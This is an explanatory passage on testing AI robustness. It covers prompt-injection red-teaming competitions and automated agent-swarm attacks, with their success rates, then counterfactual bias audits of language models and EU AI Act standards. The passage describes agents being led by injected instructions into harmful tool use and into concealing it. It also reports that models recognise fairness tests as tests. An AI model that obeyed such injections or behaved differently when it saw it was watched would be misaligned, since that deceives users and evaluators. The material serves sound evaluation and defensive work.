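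After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts by 464 participants. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. These models date from 2025, and newer ones generally resist such attacks better.

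Attacks that broke a strong model often worked on weaker ones too. Of the 44 selected attacks that had defeated Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded when replayed on each of the other models. But none of the selected attacks that had defeated the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An auditor who tests a strong model with attacks that worked on a weaker one may therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

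CAISI, the US government centre that helped to analyse the competition's data, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt to particular targets and defences. Gray Swan has therefore repeated the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

### What counts as a success

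An attack success rate depends on what the testers count as a success and which attempts they include. In the Gray Swan competition, participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted attempts, but 3.2% of all attempts. The lower figure better describes how often an attempt worked, although it may miss a few successes that nobody submitted.

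The requirement to hide the attack also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the conditions for the final answer. The 16% figure may matter more to a hospital or a bank, because the action does harm whether or not the agent mentions it.

Most of the competition's scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final answer. Checking actions is usually more reliable because it looks for a definite event in the log, while judging text leaves more room for disagreement. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judging methods to the same 14,560 runs of an agent system. The methods gave similar rates of complete success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but the rates were 7.6% and 12.6% when partial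 compliance also counted.

A program that searches for attacks may find text that fools an automated judge but doesn't make the system do anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand, and an auditor should check at least a sample.

### Repeated tries

A success rate per attempt can make a system look safer than it is, since most attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

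1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the shop's assistant wrongly pays out in response to 1% of malicious emails, and each email is an independent attempt, an attacker who sends 100 of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one refund.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test of strong attacks, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from a different one. The last column shows what the formula would predict from the first attempt:

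| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% in 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% in 15 |

The measured figures are all lower than the predictions, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an average of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario in 100 and never in the other 99, so a hundred attempts at each would still break only one. But an attacker who learns from failures could do better than the formula predicts. The tester should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts rather than calculate it from a single figure.

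Opus 5's results also show that a score of zero in one setting may not hold in another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. On the more general test, attacks on the same model still succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time.

### Stronger automated attackers

Automated red teaming makes it practical to attack a system thousands of times, and the attackers improve as language models do. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with groups of AI agents that worked together to attack a model. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the agents tried to make the model use a tool unrelated to the user's request.

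Their measure is the attack resistance rate after k attempts, the share of scenarios in which none of the first k attempts succeeded. Subtracting it from 100% gives the attack success rate. This table shows the resistance of three models as the attacker becomes stronger or gets more attempts:

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
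|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |

If the testers had used only the weaker attackers, they would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack, and could have used the rule of three to estimate a failure rate of at most about 3%. But the strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios with the same number of attempts, and in 34% with more. Argon's resistance to the Gemini 3.8 Flash attackers also fell from 100% to 92% when they could read its reasoning.

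Replayed attacks from Gray Swan's competition had also succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. As with the 12 defences in 2025, resistance to old attacks was a poor guide to resistance to new ones.

Google switched off the defences outside the model for these tests, so a customer's system would probably resist more of the attacks. The injected instructions were also mostly for harmless actions, which a model might agree to even if it would refuse harmful ones. Kurakin and colleagues chose such actions to test whether a model ignores injected instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. They add that an attacker could combine several innocent-looking steps to do damage. The results are good evidence that stronger attackers find more weaknesses, but they don't show how often customers would be harmed.

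### Do worst-case tests exaggerate the risk?

Critics argue that worst-case testing poorly reflects the conditions a system will actually meet. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the changes allowed in the CIFAR-10 ranking are unrealistically strong and that even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's altered pictures. It also finds that results on such small pictures don't carry over well to larger ones. A similar concern applies to the agent competition, where attackers could see the whole conversation. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually know less, and treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

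The critics are right that average accuracy is the better measure for accidents such as mud on a stop sign. But an opponent chooses changes deliberately, and the linear classifier that was still correct after most random changes failed when the change was chosen to cause an error.

An attacker who finds a weakness can reuse it and share it. In the agent competition, one group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A failure that is rare in a random sample can therefore become common once somebody publishes it. Detectors only partly solve this problem, since the 2021 paper found that other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect.

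The objection is still a good reason to choose a realistic threat model. For the sign reader, an attacker with a few stickers is more plausible than one who can alter every pixel inside the camera, so a test with stickers deserves more weight. But even a realistic test can't measure how likely an attack is. To estimate its probable losses, the shop has to combine the attack success rate with other evidence, such as how often people already attempt refund fraud.

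## How does counterfactual testing show what a decision depends on?

Counterfactual testing examines which features a system relies on when nobody is attacking it, whereas an attack success rate measures how easily an opponent can make it fail. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or reject loans and claims that the decisions do not depend on whether the applicant is married. An auditor can test the claim by submitting the same application twice, once with the applicant listed as married and once as single, and comparing the decisions.

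### Building the pairs

For the loan model, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose one feature that has a meaning in the task, such as marital status, age or income.
2. State in advance how the decision should respond. It should stay the same if marital status changes. It should change from approval to rejection if the applicant's age changes from 19 to 17, because the lender can't lend to minors. If income rises, the decision may improve but should not get worse.
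3. Build matched pairs of applications that are identical except for that feature.
4. Check that the altered applications could plausibly exist.
5. Run both versions of each pair with the same software and settings.
6. Count the pairs that violate the expectation.

The second step distinguishes counterfactual testing from random perturbation, which makes changes without regard to their meaning. This step also requires knowledge of the task, because an auditor cannot learn from any test whether a decision ought to depend on income.

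The realism check matters because a model's response to an impossible input may have no bearing on real use. An application from a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience is obviously impossible, but edited pictures are harder to judge. If the auditor pastes a speed-limit sign from a village street into a motorway scene, the sign reader may react to the pasted edges instead of the motorway. As a control, the auditor can cut out the sign and paste it back into its own street. If the answer changes there too, the editing is probably the cause.

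Language models can easily write matched documents, but they may change more than the auditor intended. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this risk. A language model first writes a résumé with no clues to the person's identity. A separate step then adds a single clue, such as age or disability, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. The paper also recommends scoring the résumés with a model from a different family, because a model may give higher scores to writing in its own style.

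### Invariance and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of test into a general method for language software, called CheckList. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output, as in the draft ISO standard's test with random web addresses. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one, as in the standard's test with positive phrases.

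The team tried CheckList on three commercial programs that judged whether messages to airlines were positive, negative or neutral. In one invariance test, they replaced the name of a place, for example by changing Cuba to Canada in a message asking for new flights. In one directional test, they added a phrase such as "You are lame" and recorded a failure if the program's verdict became more positive by over 0.1. These are the failure rates for the versions on sale in November 2019:

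| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Add a positive phrase | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |

The programs are long out of date, but the results show how a matched pair can expose a fault that an accuracy score hides. Microsoft's program handled insults well but compliments much less well, and a single accuracy score would have averaged the two results. In a separate trial, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't.

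The tester's expectation can also be wrong. Changing "Siberia" to "Jamaica" in "the cabin was as cold as Siberia" alters the meaning, so a program whose output changes hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The auditor should read a sample of the failures before reporting the failure rate.

### Contrast sets

A system can pass every invariance test by ignoring most of its input, so the auditor also needs to test changes that should alter the answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to existing test items that would usually change the right answer. In one item, the model has to decide whether a sentence about two dogs standing face to face is true of a pair of photographs. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

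Contrast sets reveal when a model has learned a shortcut. In one collection of sentence pairs, the word "cat" often appears when the two sentences contradict each other but almost never when the first implies the second. A model can therefore score well by treating "cat" as a sign of contradiction. If an expert edits a contradictory pair so that the first sentence implies the second, but keeps the word "cat", the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

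Gardner and colleagues score a model by its contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it gets every item right. This measure is demanding because even a model that is right 90% of the time on each of four items, with independent errors, will get all four right in only 66% of sets. They built contrast sets for ten language datasets, and models' performance fell by up to 25% compared with the original test items.

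Unlike attackers, the experts wrote their edits without checking whether they fooled a model, so that the contrast sets wouldn't be biased towards one model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues warn that passing a contrast set, like resisting an attack, doesn't prove that a model has no faults.

### Counting the flips

Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in marital status, with these results:

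| | Single version approved | Single version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Married version approved** | 600 | 45 |
| **Married version rejected** | 15 | 340 |

The decision differs in 60 pairs. In 45 of them the model approved only the married version, and in the other 15 it approved only the single version. If b is 45, c is 15 and n is the number of pairs:

flip rate = (b + c) / n = 60 / 1,000 = 6%

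net gap = (b − c) / n = 30 / 1,000 = 3 percentage points

The net gap is the difference between the approval rates, 64.5% for married applicants and 61.5% for single ones. To find out whether it could be luck, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 940 pairs with matching decisions because they don't favour either group. If the model had no overall preference, each of the 60 remaining pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

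(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 60 = 15

By chance alone, a value above 3.84 would occur in about 5% of tests, and a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur in fewer than 1 in 5,000. Some statisticians subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 14.0 here and leads to the same conclusion.

If the 60 pairs had split 30 and 30, the approval rates would be identical and McNemar's statistic would be zero, but 6% of decisions would still depend on marital status. For example, the model might favour marriage in younger applicants and penalise it in older ones. A lender that reported only the approval rates would miss that marital status changed the outcome for 60 people.

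The lender claimed that its decisions don't depend on marital status, so the flip rate is the figure to compare with the acceptance criterion. If it had claimed equal approval rates, the net gap would be the right figure.

For software that ranks people instead of approving them, Yashwant and colleagues measure how far candidates move in the ranking and how many cross the shortlist cutoff. A candidate can drop ten places and stay on the shortlist, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

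### When answers change by themselves

Many language models, unlike the loan model, sometimes give different answers to the same input, so some pairs will differ even if the feature has no effect. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical AI agent gave different answers to an identical prompt in 8.7% of comparisons, and in 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. For such a system, a 6% flip rate would be little evidence that the feature affects decisions.

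The auditor should therefore run each version several times and measure how often its answers disagree with each other. *Instability Floors* (2026) calls this rate the instability floor. Comparing it with the flip rate is less simple than it looks. Suppose the system approves one version with probability p and the other with probability q, and all runs are independent. The decisions on the two versions differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), while two runs of the same version differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives:

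flip rate − average floor = (p − q)²

Suppose a system's answers vary between runs, and it approves an application 50% of the time when the applicant is single and 60% of the time when the applicant is married. The decision then differs between the single and married versions 50% of the time, but it also differs between two runs of the same version 49% of the time on average. The 10-point gap in approval rates adds only one point to the flip rate, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise. For such a system, the auditor should run each version many times and compare the approval rates for each pair.

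### From false résumés to language models

Economists and sociologists used this method long before language models existed. They send employers false job applications that differ in a signal of race or sex, then count the replies. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the résumés with White-sounding names in that study received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

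Two identical résumés would make an employer suspicious, so researchers have to vary them or send them to different employers. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) audited 9,220 job openings with randomly generated résumés, and some openings received none with a Black-sounding name. Software can process each version of an application without retaining the other, so an auditor can build exact pairs.

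Gao and colleagues did this with 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name, one distinctively White and the other distinctively Black. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a telephone interview. The table gives the results for four of the models, with flip rates calculated from the published counts. A positive gap favours White-sounding names.

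| Model | "Yes" only to the White-sounding name | "Yes" only to the Black-sounding name | Flip rate | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.0 points |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.7 points |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names, much as human employers had. None of the 13 later models showed a statistically significant preference for White-sounding names, and most slightly favoured Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare training methods.

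GPT-oss-120b resembles the loan model with a 30–30 split. Its gap is too small to distinguish from zero, yet its answer differed in more than a tenth of the pairs. Gemma's answers differed far less often but clearly favored one side. The names may not have caused all of GPT-oss-120b's flips. Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer, but did not report how often repeating a prompt changed that answer. Young and Matthews cite research in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even with settings that should have removed all randomness.

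A name may suggest age, class or religion as well as race, and a model may respond to one unusual name rather than to a group. An auditor can check for this by swapping one White-sounding name for another. If that changes as many decisions as swapping a White-sounding name for a Black-sounding one, race probably isn't causing the changes. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels as signals of a person's group, and found that different signals for the same group can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

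### Tests that find no difference

Other recent tests have found little or no difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

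A test may find no effect because it is too weak to detect one, so Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. The analysis measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one was too wide to rule out zero. Their test can therefore detect large disparities reliably but may miss small ones. Any auditor can run the same check before reporting "no effect".

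The researchers also found that models recognise obvious tests. When all four candidates had the same application under different names, the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may only reflect how similar the applications were. To disguise the test, the researchers gave the candidates applications of different quality and balanced the names across them. An auditor can also disguise a test by submitting the two versions of a pair in separate sessions.

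Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on written cases of patients in pain, varying the patients' race and sex through labels or names. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The evidence that race and sex made little difference was strong for pain ratings, where any differences were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. It was weaker for opioid decisions, where the first of their two studies couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Responses varied much more between configurations than between patients of different race or sex. The same patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another, so an auditor should test the exact configuration the hospital uses.

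### Changing a record and changing a cause

The tests above switch a recorded attribute and leave everything else in the input as it was. In life, an attribute can influence other features. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same in a world where the person had belonged to a different group and everything influenced by the group had changed as well:

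P( Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a )

A is the attribute, a is its actual value, X is the other recorded features, U is the unrecorded background factors, and Ŷ is the decision. The notation A←a′ means setting the attribute to another value, a′, and carrying the change through to everything the attribute affects. The equation has to hold for every decision y and every possible a′. To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst estimates the person's background factors from the record, changes the attribute, and recalculates the other features and the decision.

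One of their examples is an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the insurer scores how red each car is, and:

redness = aggressiveness + group

where group is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. A driver from the group has a car with a redness of 3, so the driver's aggressiveness is 2. If the same driver had belonged to the other group, the redness would have been 2. Two ways of setting the price give these results:

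| Pricing formula | Actual price | Only the recorded group changes | Group changes and redness follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 + £100 × redness | £800 | £800 | £700 |
| £500 + £100 × (redness − group) | £700 | £800 | £700 |

The first formula does not use the driver's group, so it passes a matched-pair test, but it still charges this driver £100 extra for a taste in cars that is unrelated to accidents. The second formula uses the group to remove that effect, so it is counterfactually fair but fails the matched-pair test. An auditor who ran only the matched-pair test would have approved the first formula and rejected the second, while one who tested only for counterfactual fairness would have done the opposite.

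The causal test needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature arises. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Analysts often can't establish from data alone that the group likes red cars for reasons unrelated to aggressiveness, and an analyst who assumed otherwise would calculate a different price. Matched pairs avoid this problem because they don't need a causal model.

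Yashwant and colleagues describe matched résumés as directly implementing Kusner and colleagues' definition. This is accurate only if the attribute influences nothing else on the résumé. A woman might have attended a women's college or taken a career break to have children, and changing only the name leaves these details the same.

### Can race change while all else stays fixed?

Some legal scholars and philosophers think the matched-pair method rests on a mistaken view of what race is. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) takes its title from a television sketch in which the comedian puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. It argues that audits with matched applicants follow the same logic, because they assume that a researcher can change a person's race and keep everything else about them the same.

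Kohler-Hausmann starts from the widely held view that racial categories are products of history, including slavery, segregation and immigration law, rather than of biology. On this view, race consists partly of social relations that affect where people live, how the police treat them and how others interpret their actions. If race shapes the meaning of the other facts in a file, two files that differ only in the race listed are not otherwise equivalent. Changing the name on a résumé from Jamal to Greg may also change how an employer sees a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that a difference in treatment between matched applicants can't define discrimination, because deciding what counts as discrimination also requires a moral theory of fair treatment. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes a similar argument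 about sex.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) want researchers to state what they think race consists of and which treatment they consider fair, instead of presenting a test's results as value-free. They do not reject testing altogether.

A common reply is that an audit changes the decision-maker's perception of a person's race, not the race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that perceiving someone's race often brings with it beliefs about their wealth or criminal record, so the perception can't be isolated either. Another reply is that researchers can treat race as a bundle of elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, and study them one at a time.

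*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) compares race to a colour. If a bird that pecks at anything red is shown a crimson object, it pecks because the object is red and also because it is crimson. Nobody can make an object red without making it a particular shade, but redness can still be a cause. In the same way, race can cause worse treatment even though a researcher can change it only by changing some of the features that make it up. The researcher has to decide which features those are, and others can dispute the choice.

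Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that holding all else equal is one option among several. If y(r, v) is the decision about a person of race r with other features v, the effect of race is:

y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

A matched-pair test gives both cases the same other traits (v = v′), so it measures the effect of group membership alone. A researcher could instead let those traits differ as they typically do between the two groups, which measures the effect of group membership together with the traits that vary with it. In a reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters did not favour a Hispanic candidate when all else was equal, but did when the candidates' other traits varied with their ethnicity.

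The objection has less force against a narrow robustness claim. If the lender claims that changing the marital-status field won't change the decision, the auditor can change just that field and see, without a theory of marriage. The objection is much stronger when somebody presents the result as proof that the system doesn't discriminate. A loan model with a flip rate of zero for race could still reject most applicants from Black neighbourhoods because of their postcodes. The auditor should report which input changed and what happened, and separately compare outcomes between real groups of applicants.

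### Explaining a decision to the applicant

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome, for example "we would have approved your loan if your income had been £3,000 higher". In a counterfactual test, the auditor chooses a change and observes the decision, whereas someone producing an explanation starts with the decision they want and searches for a change that would lead to it.

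Usually there are many such changes. The applicant might also have succeeded with £5,000 less debt or two more years in the same job, and the lender can choose which to mention. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses how explanations help people challenge decisions. In one of its cases, Behm, a job applicant, blames his rejection on personality tests. He may have grounds to demand that the company revoke the decision if a different test result would have changed it, but his complaint is hard to sustain if the company would have rejected him anyway.

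An auditor can use matched pairs to test whether a system's explanations are true. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this for language models that decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient and gave its reasons, the researchers altered the medical record so that the reasons no longer applied. The best standard system changed its decision in only 65.0% of cases, and another in 48.9%.

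A clinician who checked a sample of the altered records judged only about 80% to be valid. Even if all the faulty records were among those where the decision didn't change, the best system's rate would rise only to about 81%. An unchanged decision doesn't necessarily mean that the stated reason was false, because the patient may have had another disqualifying condition that the model didn't mention. The explanation would mislead a patient who relied on it whether it was false or incomplete.

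### Irrelevant cues as a robustness problem

Most of the studies above are about fairness, but the same method can find weaknesses unrelated to people's identities. A model that relies on an irrelevant cue works well as long as the cue and the right answer appear together, and may fail when they no longer do.

Suppose that 98% of the signs showing 30 in the sign reader's test set are in towns and villages, and 2% are on motorways. The auditor moves 1,000 correctly read signs from villages to realistic motorway scenes, and the system misreads 120 of them. This fault barely changes the test score, because an extra error rate of 12% on 2% of the signs lowers accuracy by only 0.24 percentage points. If roadworks put half of these signs on motorways, the same error rate would lower accuracy by 6 points. By comparing the matched pairs, the auditor can find the weakness before conditions change,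 provided that somebody thinks of testing the background.

The order of a list is another cue that is irrelevant to a candidate's ability. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test, the candidate who appeared first gained an average of 0.11 places. That was about twice the largest effect of race in the same test, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An employer who uses a model to rank candidates should therefore shuffle the list several times and average the results.

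## How much robustness do laws and standards require?

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some systems to be robust but sets no minimum score. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in health care, education, employment and law enforcement. A model that assesses people's creditworthiness for loans is high-risk, but the shop's refund assistant probably isn't.

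### What Article 15 asks for

Under Article 15 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the expected level of robustness. An auditor can test the system against these declarations.

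The article deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from people or other systems. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system continues to learn in use, providers must also guard against feedback loops. For example, if a loan model wrongly rejects applicants from one town, there will be no repayment records to reveal the mistake, so retraining the model on its own decisions could reinforce it.

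Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It lists poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. For a sign-recognition system, fog would come under paragraph 4 and a malicious sticker under paragraph 5. Some weaknesses come under both. For example, a damaged image file that crashes a decoder could come from a faulty cable or an attacker.

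No single number would suit every system the Act covers. An accuracy of 95% might be excellent for one task but dangerous for an insulin pump, and any figure depends on the test conditions. Article 15 therefore requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In the meantime, providers have to justify their own levels.

An amending law has given providers more time to meet the Act's high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

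### The European standard is barely under way

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to use these standards, but once one is listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

In December 2025, the Spanish supervisor, AESIA, expected prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness", to be the main standard on robustness. Comments on a draft with that title closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's register (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2025). But by July, a list from Luxembourg's standards body (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026) gave the title of prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency" and included no part on accuracy or robustness.

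The German standards body's register, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now lists "Part 4: Accuracy" and "Part 5: Robustness" as projects that began on 4 August 2026. Citations of prEN 18229-2 as the robustness standard are now out of date. The committee has probably taken both subjects out of Part 2 and started again. This would match the Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness separately.

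That leaves less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that may help by letting AI standards skip the final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. But comments from the consultation have to wait for the next edition, so the first could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Work on attacks is further along, since a separate draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for consultation in May.

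### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, but it covers only neural networks, so a loan model built from decision trees would fall outside it. Part 1 is an overview, which CEN and CENELEC adopted as a European technical report in December 2023. Part 2, published in 2023, covers mathematical proofs of robustness. Part 3, on statistical tests, was still a draft in May 2026, according to DIN.

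Besides its five families of measures, the ISO/IEC draft requires developers to set thresholds and justify them in writing. They must test each difficult condition separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations, such as fog at dusk. After release, they must repeat the assessment at intervals that depend on the risk.

The draft also distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. If a speech recogniser is designed for German as spoken in Germany, a cheap microphone is a difficulty inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing on Austrian speakers doesn't commit the developer to supporting them, but a buyer in Vienna can learn from the results what to expect. An auditor should check which kind of robustness a claim covers.

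### Certificates for companies

Some developers offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence that their AI is trustworthy. This standard covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to run its AI work. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those management systems. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article from the consultancy KPMG, points out that neither standard covers the assurance of an individual AI system.

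Suppose the sign reader's developer has a procedure for testing each release in bad weather, recording the results and having a manager approve them. The team records an accuracy of 70% in fog, and the manager approves the release because few customers drive in fog. The company could keep its certificate because it followed its procedure. The certificate still helps a process reviewer, who can expect to find records, but it does not replace the fog test.

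EN 18286, a new European standard on quality management for providers under the AI Act, doesn't settle whether a particular model is robust either. It is more closely tied to the law than ISO/IEC 42001, but CEN-CENELEC describes its subject as an organisation's quality management system.

### The Spanish guide and the NIST framework

AESIA's guide to robustness, revised in December 2025, turns Article 15 into steps that a developer can follow. It is not legally binding. Its method has six steps:

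1. Decide which kinds of robustness matter, and set objectives and metrics for them.
2. Plan experiments to test them.
3. Run the experiments and record the data, outputs and results.
4. Analyse the results against the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret them together with the results of earlier experiments.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, go back and change whatever fell short.

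One of the guide's examples is a system that ranks employees for promotion. It draws on several sources of data, and a failure in one could leave an employee with an incomplete record and an unfairly low rank. The developer therefore makes the system alert staff to anyone with less information than average, and produce a second ranking that fills the gaps with estimates. This makes the law's "errors, faults or inconsistencies" testable, because an auditor can delete part of a record and check for the alert. The auditor should also delete the same part of every record, because if a source fails for everybody, nobody has less information than average and the alert may never appear.

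If a system can't guarantee its documented minimum values for robustness, the guide recommends a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down. But it also says developers don't always have to set thresholds in advance, which would let a team choose them after seeing the test results. Its advice on certifying robustness is weaker still, since it suggests software licences such as RAIL, which restrict how people may use a system but don't test how well it works.

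The US standards institute NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, and it covers many risks besides poor robustness. The suggestions under "measure" include defining acceptable limits for performance and planning what to do if a system exceeds them. NIST also suggests recording which metrics a team considered but didn't use, and which risks it decided not to measure and why. These records would help an auditor spot a developer who had tried several metrics and reported the most flattering one.

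The Spanish guide is more specific about robustness than the NIST framework, and it divides the work between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The NIST framework is easier to apply outside the EU. Both are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow the Spanish guide still has to comply with Article 15 in another way.

None of these texts divides testing into the five methods, so the table matches their wording to the closest method. The table also includes the Australian government's *Statement 28*, which separates what agencies must do from what they should do.

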